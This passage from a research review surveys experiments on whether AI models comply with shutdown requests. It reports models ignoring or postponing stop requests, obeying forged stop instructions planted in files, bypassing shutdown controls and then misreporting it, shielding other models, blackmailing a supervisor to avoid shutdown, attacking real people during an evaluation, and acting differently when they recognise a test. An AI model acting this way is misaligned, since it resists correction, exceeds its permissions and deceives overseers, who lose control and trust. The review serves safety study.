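These rates do not show whether the models were protecting themselves or just trying to finish the maths. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to separate the two explanations with a similar test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down. To comply, the model had to make that request immediately and lose its chance to submit any answers. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

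| What the instructions said | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before everything else, so keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown, but the request comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

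In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for that wording of that test.

The 7% looks worse than it is because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any response other than an immediate request as non-compliance, and the model often tried to submit early or save its results. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, which probably largely explains why it found resistance in just 9 of 100 runs with the same model.

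Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance. Whenever Gemini failed to comply in the second version, its written reasoning included a need to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. Threatening to wipe the model changed nothing, though it should have provoked any strong survival drive. The researchers do not rule out a mild preference for staying on, and think this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

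The Palisade researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, and say they never claimed otherwise. But they do not think ambiguous instructions explain all the resistance, because some remained even when the instructions gave shutdown priority. Resistance also rose when they moved the instruction from the user's message to the developer's, which should have given it more authority. Harder maths problems made almost no difference to resistance, which counts against the idea that models treated the shutdown as the real puzzle because the maths was so easy. The researchers also point out that anyone who tries enough wordings can find one that removes a particular behaviour, so its absence under one prompt is limited evidence about what happens under other prompts.

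Disagreement remains about what a clear instruction changes. In the discussion of the Google DeepMind post, one commenter argues that the models do work out that staying on helps with their task, as instrumental convergence predicts, but currently give explicit instructions more weight. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs the incentive to resist without removing it, and the incentive will grow as developers train models on longer tasks. One reply is that a goal a user sets for one session is much less dangerous than a goal a model carries from one session to the next. If developers can reliably tell a model in plain language that stopping comes first, they can deal with goals set for a single session.

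Under either account, a model that always stops when it has finished its work may still fail to stop halfway through. Operators therefore can't rely on a shutdown test of an idle system to predict whether it will stop when busy.

### Stop requests in recorded software work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in the middle of much more varied work. For each test, they cut off a recording of an agent doing a task, added a request to stop and asked a model for the next response. They used 50 recordings from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix faults in real programs; Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work through a computer's command line; and SWE-chat, which contains sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents. They used six versions of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000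 tests across the seven models.

The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask the test software to check a digital signature on the request. The next table shows how often each model postponed, refused or tried to continue the task.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
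| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

A model's rate of ignoring stop requests in one setting is a poor predictor of its rate in another. Qwen was 13 times as likely to carry on in Terminal-Bench as in SWE-bench, and DeepSeek had the highest rate in SWE-bench but not in the other two settings. The wording of the request also mattered. In Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of requests when told of an emergency elsewhere in the company, but only 2.3% when told the task was cancelled.

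Cancelling the task produced the lowest rate of resistance in all three collections. This fits the explanation that models resist in order to finish their task, since a cancelled task leaves them nothing to finish.

In most of the non-compliant responses in the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without stating a refusal. A monitor that looked only for explicit refusals and postponements would have missed 83% of non-compliance in SWE-bench and 71% in Terminal-Bench.

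Models from the same company can also differ. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a plain request to stop, with no signature to check, during 50 SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of the tasks, while its Opus 5 and Fable 5 stopped every time. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which was not tested, and these rates may not hold for new versions.

### What a signature check changes

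An agent told to stop has to decide whether the message came from its operator. Biyani and colleagues therefore compared the main tests with a smaller set in which requests had no signature and the instructions named no trusted operator. They counted every failure to stop as non-compliance in the smaller set, but their non-compliance rates for the main tests leave out replies in which the model neither stopped nor did any work. For a fair comparison, the next table counts every failure to stop in both sets.

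| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.6% | 8.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.4% | 16.0% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
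| Fable 5 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models stopped more reliably in Terminal-Bench when they could check the request. DeepSeek did much worse, mostly because it more often replied without either stopping or doing any work. The signature procedure may have confused it. Fable 5 scored 0% for non-compliance in Terminal-Bench, but it did not always stop, because it gave no valid answer in 6.1% of tests. An invalid answer may be harmless in a test, but an operator who needs a system to stop also has to plan for unclear replies.

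Some models may have complied because of the request's wording rather than the signature check. Each request in the main tests included a line describing it as a signed directive from the operator. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7% of its Terminal-Bench tests, though it obtained a confirmed signature in only 7% of them. Qwen seems to have depended more on the check. It failed to comply in 1.8% of the Terminal-Bench tests in which it received confirmation and 28.7% of the others. But Qwen chose when to check, so it may have checked mainly when it was already likely to stop.

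A model may not stop even after receiving confirmation that a request to stop is genuine. In SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had received this confirmation. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown, then postponed the shutdown because it had not submitted a finished repair.

### The reasons models gave

Another AI model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they stated. Each column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding.

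| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looked suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task came first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work was nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The model agreed to stop but chose "postpone" | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| The request was a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

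These reasons call for different remedies. A model that doubts a request needs a better way to verify it, while a model that puts its task first needs different instructions or training. A model that agrees to stop but chooses the wrong command may need only clearer commands. In SWE-chat, nearly half of the non-compliant responses to a plain "stop now" were mistakes of this last kind. Qwen gave almost all of those non-compliant responses, so its 18% non-compliance rate for that request greatly overstates how often it was unwilling to stop.

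Some models respond to a request to stop by trying to finish quickly. In one version of the request, the agent was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop immediately, and Kimi responded that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". When the requests had no signature to check, Fable 5 failed to stop in 70% of the Terminal-Bench tests that used this version, compared with 4% of those in which a human overseer ordered an emergency halt. Operators could avoid some of this confusion by telling the agent to stop without explaining why.

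The timing of a stop request affected the models differently. DeepSeek's non-compliance in SWE-bench rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of a recording to 6.1% in the last, and more responses near the end said that the work was almost done. Qwen's rate in Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it questioned fewer requests. A company that tested both models only at the start of a task would have underestimated DeepSeek's later non-compliance and overestimated Qwen's.

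A model's stated reasons are still weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. Biyani and colleagues warn that the labels describe the models' explanations, not their motives. In SWE-bench, more than half of the responses offered no explanation.

### Missing a genuine stop and obeying a false one

Qwen's suspicion would have been useful if the requests had been forged. Agents read web pages, files and messages from strangers, any of which could contain an instruction to stop. A system can therefore err by ignoring a genuine request or by obeying a forged one.

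Biyani and colleagues tested the second error by hiding fake requests to stop in files and database results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. They gave each model 32 of these requests, with no signature to check. Every fake request said that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, so the fairest comparison is with genuine requests that used the same wording.

| Model | Genuine requests missed, all wordings | Genuine requests missed, same wording | Forged requests obeyed |
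|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |

Across all wordings, the models that missed the fewest genuine requests were generally the easiest to stop with a forged one. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that cannot verify a request's source can avoid one of these errors only by making more of the other. The middle column is more encouraging, because Fable 5 missed about 2 of 50 genuine requests in that wording and obeyed 1 of 32 forged ones, so it could usually tell them apart even without a signature. These samples are small, and a determined attacker would try more convincing forgeries.

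How suspicious a system should be depends on the cost of each error. Let $q$ be the chance that a request is genuine, $D$ the damage from ignoring a genuine stop and $W$ the work lost by obeying a forged one. Stopping is better on average when

$$qD > (1-q)W, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{W}{D+W}.$$

If stopping for a forged request wastes $100 of work and ignoring a genuine one causes $9,900 of damage, the system should stop whenever the probability $q$ that the request is genuine exceeds 1%. For a system that runs a power grid, an unnecessary stop might do as much damage as a missed one, which would raise the threshold to 50%. A dependable signature makes the choice much easier by moving $q$ close to 0 or 1. But it identifies only the key that signed the request, so it would not reveal that the operator's key had been stolen. Biyani and colleagues hid forged requests only in tests without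 a signature check, so their results do not show how well models with one would reject forgeries.

False stops also distort the record. Suppose a company's agents receive 10 genuine requests and 100 forged ones in a year, all in this wording, and respond at Gemini's rates. They would stop about 91 times, and in about 81 of those cases no operator had decided to stop them. Unless the company logs who sent each request, the attacks will look like repeated system failures.

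### When the permitted route is blocked

A model can also interfere with controls when nobody has asked it to stop. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven office-like tasks in which an agent could follow official procedures or take a useful shortcut, such as spending another team's budget. In some tasks, the shortcut meant interfering with shutdown or maintenance controls. Ten models did each task three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took a shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts.

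The rates under different conditions help to explain why the others did. Each condition covered 210 runs.

| Conditions | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

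The models rarely took a shortcut unless it helped with the task, and they did so most often when it was the only way to succeed. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. These results fit the view that models resist controls to complete a task, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that behaviour alone cannot establish the motive. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

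A small follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests a simple remedy. In the three most troublesome tasks, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. That fell to 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy, or a clear statement of the limit in the prompt, worked equally well. An operator who wants an agent to leave its controls alone should therefore give it an approved way to report that it can't finish the task.

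Some models also misreported what they had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the controls that would have shut down an expensive training job, then wrote that it had avoided bypassing them. The conditions allowed the shortcut, and the researchers say such mismatches do not prove deliberate deception. But an operator who relied on the report would have believed the controls were untouched.

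### Protecting other models

Companies increasingly use one AI system to monitor another, so shutdown resistance could come from a model that nobody is trying to stop. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which Yujin Potter and colleagues found models acting to preserve other models. The researchers suggest the cause may be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models might also be reproducing patterns in human writing, where people often protect one another.

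Whatever the cause, this behaviour could weaken an off switch by undermining the "notice" premise. If a monitoring model shielded a failing one, the operators would receive no alarm, even if the failing model itself did nothing to resist.

Davaripour (2026) notes in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* that Matteo Migliarini and colleagues study self-preservation through decisions about replacing software. They swap the roles in each decision. If a model favours replacement in one role and opposes it in the other, the merits of the software cannot explain the change. This test comes closer to measuring a bias than the maths test does, because the model has no unfinished task to protect. But it measures what a model recommends, and making a biased recommendation is very different from interfering with a switch.

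Davaripour tried to remove shutdown avoidance from a very small model by altering its internal activity. Across 96 new shutdown scenarios, this changed the model's answer from continuing to stopping in only two, and in each of those only when the options appeared in one particular order.

### Acting before the request arrives

ShutdownMod measures only what a model does after it receives a shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant. Their results are therefore evidence about how models respond to shutdown requests, but they leave the "independence" premise mostly untested.

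An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to testing whether a model will try to prevent its own shutdown. As Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was contrived, but it shows that a model can act against a shutdown before anyone has asked it to stop.

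Palisade's test also gave models a chance to interfere before the shutdown took effect. Biyani and colleagues suggest building similar opportunities into ordinary tasks. This is harder than inserting a request to stop, because researchers have to decide in advance what counts as improper influence. For example, if an agent reports good progress and its operator leaves it running, someone has to check whether the report was true.

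The tests also use goals that researchers supply, such as repairing a program. A model might have acquired a different goal in training, and its response to an interrupted repair may be weak evidence of how it would defend that goal. Biyani and colleagues propose testing models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post suggested testing a conflict between shutdown and a drive created by training. Rajamanoharan or a colleague replied that they would expect stronger resistance in that case.

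The software-work tests are also limited because they recorded what a model replied but did not shut down a live agent. A model can reply that it has stopped while a program it started keeps running.

### Tests that look like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which could make the model look safer than it is. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always stops in those, but ignores 10% of requests to stop when it thinks the situation is real. Testers would measure a non-compliance rate of 1%, a tenth of the rate in ordinary use.

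Suspecting a test can also make a model less likely to comply with shutdown. In the maths test, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of its non-compliant runs. The figure was 89% among non-compliant runs where it had been instructed to allow shutdown. Google DeepMind's researchers compare this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game might assume that the real puzzle is how to take it anyway.

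Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests less recognisable by using real developers' sessions. Two other AI models judged how much each transcript resembled an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark recordings averaged 0.92 and 0.97 even before the stop request. The SWE-chat recordings averaged 0.43 before it and 0.79 afterwards, so the request made them look much more like tests. Even so, the same judges gave a similar score, 0.81, to a separate collection of transcripts from real use. The transcripts may not have looked the same to the model being tested as they did to the judges.

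Looking for remarks about being tested is unlikely to be enough. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks of this kind in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. As cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

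Explanations based on a model's written reasoning may also become harder to check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Rajamanoharan and Nanda could see from Gemini's reasoning that it suspected a puzzle. If a future model's reasoning revealed less, the same behaviour would be much harder to interpret.

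A model's claim that it believed a situation was simulated is not enough reason, however, to dismiss its bad behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incident did not involve a shutdown request, but the same caution applies when a model justifies resisting shutdown by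 calling it a puzzle.

### From unfinished tasks to catastrophes

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too, but disputes the inference that models would resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's study, the most comprehensive that Thorstad examines, used a single kind of task in which resistance did no significant harm. Thorstad adds that the resistance came largely from Grok 4, and that Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated it in the models they tested by giving clearer instructions.

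Later experiments weaken parts of this case. ShutdownMod found non-compliance in three sets of software tasks and in models from several companies. In Palisade's study, Grok 4 resisted shutdown more often than the other models only when the researchers had told the models to allow it. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. Clearer instructions work well when an operator has foreseen the conflict, but an emergency may involve a conflict that nobody foresaw.

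Thorstad's point about harm is still valid, because none of these experiments shows a model choosing to continue towards a catastrophe after a clear request to stop. The newer results also give some support to the optimistic side, since GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6 stopped in at least 98% of tests in every collection when they could check the request.

People who worry about catastrophe can reply that nobody could safely run the experiment Thorstad asks for, so its absence is weak evidence that models would stop. They can also cite the argument in the Google DeepMind discussion that training on longer tasks will strengthen the incentive to stay on, though existing experiments do not test this prediction about future models. Mythos 5 was willing to attack when it could say that real people would suffer, which is some reason to doubt that high stakes alone would restrain a model. However, attacking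 someone during an assigned task is different from defying an order to stop.

Researchers could narrow the gap by increasing the simulated harm from continuing in stages and recording whether models become more or less willing to stop. The results would be directly relevant to Thorstad's objection. However, each stage would be harder to disguise as ordinary work than the last, so a model that stopped every time might be responding either to the danger or to signs that it was being tested.
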